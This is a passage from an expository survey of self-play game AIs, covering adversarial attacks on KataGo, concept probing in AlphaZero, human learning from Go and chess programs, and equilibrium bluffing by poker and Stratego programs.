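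KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, and it won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One improved the attacker and the defender in turn over nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of network. Each row below gives the result of an encircling attack trained against that kind of program.

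| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, practice with newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

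The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Yet practice against one kind of ring did not carry over to rings of other sizes and shapes, although people find them all about equally easy to handle. The team also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, because a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing.

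KataGo's developer suspected the network design, because the network evaluates positions from small neighbourhoods of the board and might have learned a local test of group safety that fails for large rings. The replacement, a vision transformer, can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play the likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to build the position that would expose it. They did not test this directly. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or the method behind the Stratego agent DeepNash, might find such attacks and train the agent to resist them.

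### Blind spots in Nim

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, but mathematicians have known how to play Nim perfectly since 1901, so researchers can check every choice. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

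Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The columns, from left to right, contain 1, 2, 2 and 5 ones. Removing the heap of nine leaves 0, 2, 2 and 4 ones, all even, so this move wins.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on this five-heap board and on versions with six and seven heaps. With five heaps, its network picked winning moves far more often than chance. With seven, its choices were almost indistinguishable from random ones, and it predicted the winner barely better than chance. The program's rating against earlier versions of itself still rose for a while, then levelled off after about 420 rounds of training.

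They say the network fails because the rule depends on every heap. If a small part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest gives no clue to who is winning, whereas the visible part of a chess or Go board usually gives some. A network that has learned half of the rule therefore forecasts hardly any better, and its poor forecasts do little to guide the search.

The program was small, with at most 100 simulations per move, and the result also depends on the network's input. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a page about Riis's later work, compares a network given only the current board with one also given the previous position. The network given only the current board stays near chance, while the other can learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move, which is a much simpler task if the counts were even before that move. People rarely find the binary rule through play either; they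 learn it from someone who knows the mathematics.

Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. Self-play rewards being a champion, and a champion can steer games away from positions it handles badly. The encircling attacks work by steering KataGo into such positions.

In a game against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves. In a later test of the same position, it still missed the mate after examining more than a million positions, although its network had ranked the correct first move second-best. A conventional chess engine would normally find such a mate almost at once.

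### Perfect play that experts cannot explain

Endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program builds one by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. The calculation uses no training or human games, and unlike self-play, it covers every one of these positions.

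In one position with a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights, the stronger side can force checkmate, but the fastest win takes 262 moves. For long stretches, the pieces move without visible progress. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. Experts can look up each move to verify that it is correct, but they cannot explain its purpose.

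Some of the strangeness comes from insisting on the fastest win. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 turns or fewer, while the quickest human methods take about 50 but pass through stages that people can remember, such as completing one side. Similarly, in many chess endings a person can choose a slower win with a clear plan. Perfect play with a king and pawn against a lone king even follows rules that beginners learn. But nobody has found a comparable plan for the 262-move win. By contrast, the rule for perfect play in Nim takes only a few sentences to explain, yet the self-play program failed to master it.

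## What chess and Go programs know and whether people can learn it

How familiar a move looks doesn't reliably show whether the program chose it for reasons a person would recognise. Researchers have therefore searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts, and have tried to teach grandmasters some ideas that the network appears to have and people do not. Go offers a much larger test of whether people can learn from these programs, because professionals have been able to study with superhuman ones since about 2017.

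### How a linear probe works

Chess suits this research because programmers had already written many human concepts as code. The 2016 version of Stockfish gives a position separate scores for material, king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues used these scores and programmed 116 more concepts, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king.

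AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers. A linear probe tests whether a simple weighted sum of one layer's numbers can recover a concept. The team worked as follows:

1. They took 100,000 positions from human games and ran the concept's code on each one to get the correct answer, c.
2. They gave the same positions to the network and recorded the numbers, z, at one layer.
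3. They searched for weights w and a constant b that bring the sum g(z) = wᵀz + b as close as possible to c, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. They scored the result on 30,000 new positions.
5. They repeated all this for every layer and for many saved stages of training.

In the third step, the probe makes the following quantity as small as it can:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(w^{\top}z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

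The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the 16,384 numbers. The probe must be simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces.

For concepts with a numerical value, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c_m - g(z_m)\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c_m - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

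Here c̄ is the average value of the concept. Suppose Stockfish scores three positions at −2, 0 and 2 pawns, and the probe gives −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 0.75. A probe that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 85% of the time scores 0.70.

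A probe can score high just because a concept is easy to calculate from the board, so the team also trained probes on the raw board and on the numbers inside an untrained network. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training must have made the concept easier to read.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Many concepts passed this test. By the tenth layer, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. The same probe predicted it very poorly before 16,000 steps. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run from a different random start produced similar results.

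Probes did poorly on several pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may lack these concepts, but the penalty on weights may also explain the poor results, because information about pawns is probably spread over more of the board than information about a queen.

One of the more surprising concepts was whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. The probe's accuracy on this rose from layer to layer, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead even before the search begins. The probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also suggest this. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* examines the positions where the prediction and the score differed most. In all 12 where the prediction was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such captures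 because its search plays out exchanges before scoring the position, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself.

The team then tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of the result from human concepts alone. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the piece values that best explained the forecasts were close to those in chess textbooks, where a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five. Beginners also learn the values of the pieces first. These are correlations, so the network may be using something that tends to accompany king safety rather than king safety itself.

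Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of these results, using 100 games from each of three pairings. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued material better, and the version at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better. In his view, the version at 128,000 steps was more reliable at judging which attacks would succeed. Kramnik could therefore describe AlphaZero's progress in ordinary chess terms, and his description fits the probe results. But he did not compare versions from later training, which produced the strongest play.

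### Opening moves in training and in history

AlphaZero did not go through the openings in the same order as people did. The team measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy in bits. An entropy of H bits means the moves are as varied as if White chose among 2^H moves with equal probability.

| First moves | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
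| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76–3.02 bits | 7–8 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

People almost always opened by advancing the king's pawn at first and gradually accepted alternatives, whereas AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves and discarded most of them. This difference is partly built in, because AlphaZero starts as a random network with no tradition to follow. The human data for the first four centuries also come from only 135 games, and random noise in self-play keeps some probability on moves that AlphaZero would otherwise have dropped.

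Chance can affect which opening moves AlphaZero prefers. In the Ruy Lopez, an old opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move, Black has two main replies. The traditional one attacks the bishop with the rook's pawn. The other, the Berlin Defence, brings out Black's other knight. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik used it successfully at the top level. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts. In two runs the network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave the pawn move a probability almost as high.

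Chess theorists now regard the replies as about equally good, so neither offered AlphaZero much advantage over the other. A researcher who compared only one run with human games from 1980 could have concluded that AlphaZero plays this opening traditionally or that it had overturned the tradition, depending on the run. At least where several moves are about equally good, a program may differ from human players no more than two training runs of the same program differ from each other.

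### Whether a falling probe score shows alien thinking

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network and came to a less reassuring conclusion, that its early layers represent chess much as people do but the later ones, which choose the move, are increasingly alien. They tested six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their best probes recognised the concepts about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but only 50–65% of the time by layer 15 of 18.

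The result is not direct evidence about self-play, because the network's developers trained it to predict another engine's evaluations. The network plays at grandmaster level without search, but it might have learned different concepts if it had trained on its own games.

Falling scores in late layers also have a more ordinary explanation. In AlphaZero, too, probes for threats and for the balance of material did best in an early layer and much worse later on. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. For many other concepts, the score rose over the first ten layers and then stayed level.

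The probes may also have had too few training examples. Lomasov and colleagues drew their standard positions from a collection of 1,500, compared with the 100,000 that trained a typical AlphaZero probe. One of their three types of probe was a small neural network that could use information from the whole layer, so with enough examples it should have done at least as well as the simpler probes. It scored only 57–67% on standard chess, while the best simple probe scored 77–86%. This suggests that a low score can result from too few examples, not only from a missing concept. High scores in the early layers are ambiguous too, because those layers are still close to the raw board.

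The team also tried Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Probes trained on standard chess identified knight outposts with 84% accuracy in standard positions but 72% in 240 Chess960 positions. The team read this drop as a sign that the network had memorised patterns and not learned the concept. But the probes had not trained on Chess960, so the drop may be due to the probes and not the network. The network also plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, which is a better sign that it depends on familiar patterns.

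To test whether stronger programs think less like people, it is more informative to compare AlphaZero at different stages of training than to compare its layers, which all belong to the same program. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers, although AlphaZero was still improving. That fits with AlphaZero's tendency to sacrifice pieces. But a simple count of the difference in material remained easy to read, so AlphaZero may have moved away from Stockfish's formula without losing the human concept behind it.

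A stronger test than probing would be to change the network's representation of a concept and see whether its moves change. This is hard to do cleanly, because chess concepts overlap and an artificial change may produce values that don't normally occur inside the network. Its later layers might then produce nonsense, whether or not the network uses the concept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

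To find ideas that people may lack, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without defining them first, as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes. When AlphaZero's search considers a position, it ends up with a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of the network's numbers that is higher at every step of the preferred line than at the matching step of the rejected lines:

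$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} > v^{\top} z_t^{-}$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, and v is the list of weights. Among the lists that satisfy the inequality, the method chooses one with small weights, most of them zero. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, it reverses the inequality. Each list of weights is a candidate concept, and the positions where it separates preferred lines from rejected ones serve as examples.

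Most candidates weren't useful, so the team applied two filters. They first checked whether another program could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

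The other filter was for novelty. The team collected the network's numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept could pass this filter even if someone had already thought of it.

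Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

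| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move. The grandmasters were familiar with each idea but not with the combination, and one of them described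 a related plan as useful but "not natural".

Four people and about 50 answers in each round are too few to say how much grandmasters can learn this way. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. No comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts, so the improvement may partly come from a general lesson to look for quiet, unexpected moves. The researchers had controlled for this when they taught the early version of AlphaZero.

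The study also cannot show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero has learned, because its filters removed nearly all the candidate concepts as hard to teach to another program. It does show that learning to use a concept is different from being able to explain it. The researchers had difficulty describing the concepts they found. They could link one to human ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but said it was not clear exactly what its examples had in common.

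### What changed in professional Go

Go professionals have had years to learn from programs, far more practice than the four grandmasters had. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* links the rise in the quality of their play after AlphaGo to a rise in novelty. Shin and colleagues measured the quality of each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move and after the alternatives. Scientific American reports that they simulated 10,000 continuations after each of the 5.8 million moves. This adds up to the 58 billion game patterns mentioned in City University of Hong Kong's *Unleashing human potential*.

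They measured a game's novelty by the first move, up to move 60, at which it departed from every earlier game on record. A departure on move 9 therefore counted as more novel than one on move 15. In another study, Choi and colleagues dated the improvement in quality more precisely. According to *Computers and chess masters*, they found that move quality was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most.

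These measures do not show how well players understand their new moves. A professional who memorises a program's suggestion and plays it in a game scores well on quality, because a similar program scores the moves. If nobody has played the move before, it also counts as novel. The link between novelty and quality is a correlation, and Shin and colleagues say only that exploring new moves may have helped players make better decisions.

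The change looks much smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Its main measure uses only the first two moves, one by each player. Treating symmetrical openings as the same, Beheim found 256 different pairs, and the eight most common account for 90% of the games. He then calculated how much the mix of pairs changed from one period to the next. This rate of change jumped in 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but soon returned to its earlier level. Moves three to five followed a similar pattern. The changes were far greater in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned centuries-old openings.

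The measure compares each year with the one before, so a permanent change made in a single year would also show up as a brief jump. The return to the earlier level therefore does not mean that players went back to their old openings. But Beheim has other evidence that the change was modest. He mapped games by how similar their first 50 moves were, and no new cluster appeared after AlphaGo.

The two studies are compatible because players can keep their first two moves and still change what follows. The 3-3 invasion, which professionals began to use differently between 2017 and 2018, usually comes after those moves. Many games can also differ from earlier recorded games by move 20 without creating a new family of openings.

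Beheim takes the stability as a sign that people and self-trained programs had independently arrived at similar openings. He left out games involving programs, so he infers this from what people kept playing, not from a direct comparison. He points out that AlphaGo's play would have seemed revolutionary in 1916 and totally alien to players of the feudal era. Some of the resemblance between people and programs in Go is therefore recent and came from a century of human experiment.

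Neural-network engines affected chess players less than Go players. *Computers and chess masters* analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their quality had improved fairly steadily over four decades. Neural-network engines had made no significant difference to the best players by 2021, even though Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had changed his style. One likely reason is that chess players had already been training with superhuman engines for nearly 20 years, whereas Go players had nothing comparable before AlphaGo.

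### Passing machine strategies from person to person

Professionals can consult a program again whenever they forget what it taught them. Two laboratory experiments tested whether a machine's strategy survives when people can only learn it from one another. Both used a puzzle in which players follow links through a network and gain or lose points on each link. People tend to avoid links with a large immediate loss, even when those links lead to bigger gains later.

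In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, 177 people played in chains of eight. Each player watched the previous player's solution once and then tried the same puzzle. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that accepted early losses. On puzzles where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same position in an all-human chain. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which could have been chance, and later players had none. Although people did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, they copied them less than equally high-scoring human solutions because the losses put them off.

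Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, found a more lasting effect. They divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early, which opened links worth 400 points each. This could earn up to 2,650 points, while a player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000. The machines learned this strategy in about five minutes by training on 1,000 networks. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it.

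In nine of the 15 mixed populations, at least one person used the strategy in every later generation, including the last, four generations after the machines were gone. In the other six, people learned the strategy and then lost it. About 30–50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing. The grandmasters' concepts were much harder to put into words.

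Several differences between the experiments made the strategy more likely to survive in the later one. Players could see the average scores of five people or machines from the previous generation and choose whom to learn from, and 87% chose the highest scorer. They then watched a solution to each of four networks, copied it and solved the same network themselves. In the earlier experiment, players watched one 15-second demonstration of each puzzle and went straight on to their own attempt. The later experiment's strategy was also a single rule that worked on every network.

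The researchers chose this puzzle after pilot studies with others, in which people found simpler strategies without help and could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Similarly, in their computer simulations, machines had the most lasting influence when people rarely found the strategy themselves, could learn it easily and could see that it worked better. Strategies in Go and chess often fail the last two conditions. A sacrifice may pay off only 30 moves later, and a single win or loss gives a player little information about whether it was sound.

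## Poker and Stratego: how hidden information leads to bluffing

Libratus, Pluribus, DeepNash and Ataraxos trained without human games, yet all four bluff. Bluffing follows from the rules of any game in which players can bet on cards that others cannot see, not only from the nerve and face-reading that people often associate with it. In a small enough game, the right amount of bluffing is easy to calculate.

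### The arithmetic of a bluff

Suppose two poker players have one bet left to make and the pot contains 1 unit. The bettor's hand is certain either to win or to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet nothing (check) or bet an amount s. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and then the better hand wins everything.

Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins the pot and the bet, 1 + s, against a bluff and loses s against a winning hand. If bluffs are so rare that calling loses on average, the opponent should always fold, and the bettor could then profit by bluffing more. If bluffs are so common that calling gains, the opponent should always call, and the bettor should stop bluffing. Neither player has a reason to change only when calling gains exactly nothing:

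$$b(1+s) - (1-b)s = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{s}{1+2s}$$

The same reasoning gives the opponent's probability of calling, c. A bluff wins 1 when the opponent folds and loses s when the opponent calls. It must also break even, or the bettor would bluff always or never:

$$(1-c) - cs = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

When a player bets the size of the pot, one third of those bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call half the time. When the bet is 20 times the pot, about 49% should be bluffs, and the opponent should call about 5% of the time.

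| Bet, as a multiple of the pot | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets the opponent calls | Average gain from a winning hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 1.67 |
| 20 | 49% | 5% | 1.95 |

The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, but they increase what winning hands earn, because an opponent who has to call some bets will sometimes call a winning hand. Without bluffs, a winning hand would earn only the pot, 1 unit.

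The last column also shows why a program might make very large bets. In this game, a larger bet always earns more, provided the bettor has enough losing hands to bluff with. That isn't always true in real poker, because the opponent may hold the best hand and call. Very large bets therefore suit situations like this example, where the bettor often has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one and the opponent probably has something in between.

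A program that trains against a copy of itself can find these rates without a built-in concept of bluffing. If the copy folds too often, betting with losing hands makes money, and training makes such bets more common. If the program then bets too many losing hands, the copy learns to call more often.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Libratus and Pluribus learned by a regret method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program keeps separate regret totals for each decision point, which is defined by everything the player can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It can calculate what each alternative action would have earned because it can use the other player's current policy to work out how that player would have replied. It updates one player's totals in one training round and the other's in the next.

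Write v_t(a) for what action a would have earned in round t and p_t(a) for the probability the program gave it. The total after T rounds, and the usual rule for choosing the next probabilities, are

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v_t(a) - \sum_{a'} p_t(a')\,v_t(a')\Big], \qquad p_{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R_T(a'),0)}$$

If no total is positive, the program chooses evenly among the actions.

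Suppose that in the one-bet game the program bluffs with a losing hand a quarter of the time, while its copy calls 30% of pot-sized bets. A bluff would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and a check earns 0. The program's current policy averages a quarter of 0.4, or 0.1, so it adds 0.3 to the total for bluffing and subtracts 0.1 from the total for checking. If these were its only totals, it would bluff every time in the next round, and the copy's total for calling would start to rise. The two policies can keep shifting in response to each other, but their averages over all rounds approach equilibrium. At equilibrium with pot-sized bets, one third of bets are bluffs and the copy calls half of all bets.

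The method works on large games because the program can treat each decision point separately. Perolat and colleagues explain that keeping regret low at every decision point also keeps it low for the whole policy. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret shrinks towards zero. Pluribus gave later rounds more weight to speed up early progress. After 100 rounds, the first round, when play was random, counted for 1/5,050 of the total instead of 1/100.

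Full no-limit hold'em has too many decision points for separate totals, so both programs prepared a coarse plan in advance and refined it during play. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe sorting the last betting round's 2.4 billion possible card combinations into 1.25 million groups. Libratus's advance plan treated all the combinations in a group as identical. The researchers also limited the bet sizes in the plan. Most were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, roughly based on the sizes that earlier poker programs used, and a separate algorithm chose some others. Self-play determined how often the plan used each of these sizes with each hand.

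Refining the plan during play is harder than searching in chess, where a position has the same value however the players reached it. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Pluribus therefore computes how it would act with every hand it could hold before acting with the one it has. When it looks ahead, it also lets each player choose among four ways of continuing, including ones that favour folding, calling or raising. If its plan bluffs too often, the simulated opponents can call more often, which lowers the plan's estimated value.

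### The matches against professionals

Over 20 days in January 2017, Libratus played against four specialists in two-player poker: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The four players shared a $200,000 prize, most of which depended on their results. Pluribus played in one format against five people drawn each day from a pool of 13 professionals. In another, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies of the program. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately team up.

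The usual measure of a poker player's results is thousandths of a big blind won per hand. The big blind is the larger of two bets that players must make before the other betting starts.

| Match | Hands | Program's average win | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | not given |
| One Pluribus with five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
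| Five copies of Pluribus with one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. It beat each of the four players, and if the hands were independent, the probability of a margin that large by luck alone would be about 0.0002. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that betting sites had made the program a 4-to-1 underdog because its predecessor had lost to professionals 20 months earlier.

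The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical correction to remove much of the luck, but a range of two standard errors around 48 still just includes zero. Their one-sided test of whether the program was ahead gave p-values of 0.028 and 0.014 for the two arrangements. Ferguson's losses were small enough to be due to chance. Pluribus also has no minimax guarantee with six players, so the case for it rests on these results.

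### Familiar ideas, unfamiliar bets

The professionals easily recognised the programs' approach. Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies, which good players also aim for. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), he says "most people just can't" choose in a perfectly random way and do so consistently.

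Pluribus also rediscovered the standard advice against limping, which means matching the big blind without raising before the shared cards appear. Professionals consider this a mistake for everyone except the player who has already put in half of the big blind. Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped because the results were poor, with the same exception. AlphaZero dropped the French Defence in a similar way, but in this case the program's conclusion agreed with that of people.

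Libratus's bet sizes were less familiar. In *Science AMA Series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that people typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. They also said that people can manage only one or two bet sizes in a situation, whereas Libratus could balance about ten. The players gave similar accounts. Kim put the number at perhaps 10 or 15 and said that using so many correctly would be far too complicated for a person. McAulay, whom Scharre (2023) quotes in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, spoke of three, four or five sizes and thought no human could do the same.

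Using several bet sizes is hard because each needs its own share of bluffs, which in the one-bet game ranges from 25% at half the pot to 49% at 20 times the pot. The player also has to spread strong hands across the sizes, because an opponent who noticed that the player never bet one size with a strong hand would exploit it. Someone who always bets the same amount has only one share of bluffs to get right. People may therefore be right to simplify, since a player could lose more by using ten sizes badly than by using one well.

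Pluribus also made many more leads than professionals do. A lead, or donk bet, is a bet that opens a new betting round, made by a player who ended the previous round by calling. Professionals usually consider this a mistake, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. The usual thinking is to let the player who showed strength in the last round bet again. Pluribus's winning record suggests that leading more often is compatible with very strong play, but it does not show that the leads contributed to its success, because nobody tested a version that played the same way without them.

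Nautilus reports that halfway through the Libratus match, Kim felt as though his opponent could see his cards. The program did not even use the cards that players revealed at the end of a hand. The one-bet game may explain this feeling. Against a balanced pot-sized bet, even a perfect opponent calls half of the bettor's winning hands and folds to half of the bluffs, so half of the opponent's decisions turn out to be wrong once the cards are known. Against a bet of 20 times the pot, 49% are wrong, and nearly all of those errors are folds to a bluff.

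The professionals could see those errors because every evening they received a record of all the hands Libratus had held that day. Normally, players see an opponent's cards only in hands that reach a final comparison. The professionals still lost, but that is little evidence of how well they understood the program, since an exact equilibrium policy would not lose on average even to an opponent who knew every probability in it. Libratus only approximated such a policy, and Scharre reports that the players occasionally found situations it handled badly, which the researchers then had it work on overnight.

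Professionals later took up the very large bets. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Brown says that betting more than the pot was one of the main things the players planned to do more of after the match, and that it has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Good players had neglected such bets partly because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. Brown also says that professionals now routinely train with poker programs. He built Libratus and gives no counts of bets before and after 2017, so his account is weaker evidence than the Go studies. There is no similar report about leads. Brown said only, in 2019, that he hoped some of Pluribus's strategies might change how professionals play.

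### How DeepNash learned Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. A table of regrets needs an entry for every decision point, which is feasible for up to about 10^14 of them, but Stratego's game tree has about 10^535 positions. DeepNash therefore used a neural network to choose its starting arrangement and its moves. It did not search ahead or explicitly guess the opponent's pieces.

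Under its training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, a player who chooses action a, with probability π(a), receives

$$r'(a) = r(a) - \eta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Here r is the normal reward, π_ref is the reference policy, and η sets the strength of the change. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum. An action earns less reward the more often the player uses it relative to the reference policy. Training makes actions that do better than the policy's average more common. With the changed rewards, it settles at a fixed point, which becomes the next reference policy.

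Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. They started from a reference in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time, with η at 0.2. At the first fixed point, the matching player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. Using that fixed point as the next reference gives about 47% and 39%, and repeating the step gives 48% and 50%. The sequence provably converges to equilibrium in small games like this one, but in Stratego the network can only approximate each step.

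The team then removed very unlikely moves and some obvious mistakes from the trained policy. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, also helped them find weaknesses in successive versions. DeepNash used no human games, but human judgment about good play still somewhat influenced its development.

DeepNash was an expert Stratego player but not a superhuman one. It won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, which put it third in the site's rankings, but its opponents were weaker than that ranking suggests. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the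 highest-ranked players who tried it.

### Bluffing with pieces

In Stratego, a player bluffs by moving a piece as if it were a different one. The strongest piece is the 10, and the Scout, a 2, is one of the weakest. The Spy is weaker still, but it captures the 10 if it attacks first. In one game on Gravon, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, as a player might with the 10. The opponent mistook the Scout for the 10, brought up the Spy to capture it, and lost the Spy to the Scout.

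In another game, DeepNash did the reverse. It moved its unrevealed 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked with an 8 and lost the 8. In a third game, it brought a Scout close to the enemy 10, where it looked like a Spy. The threat let DeepNash capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later, and the opponent never learned that the piece was a Scout.

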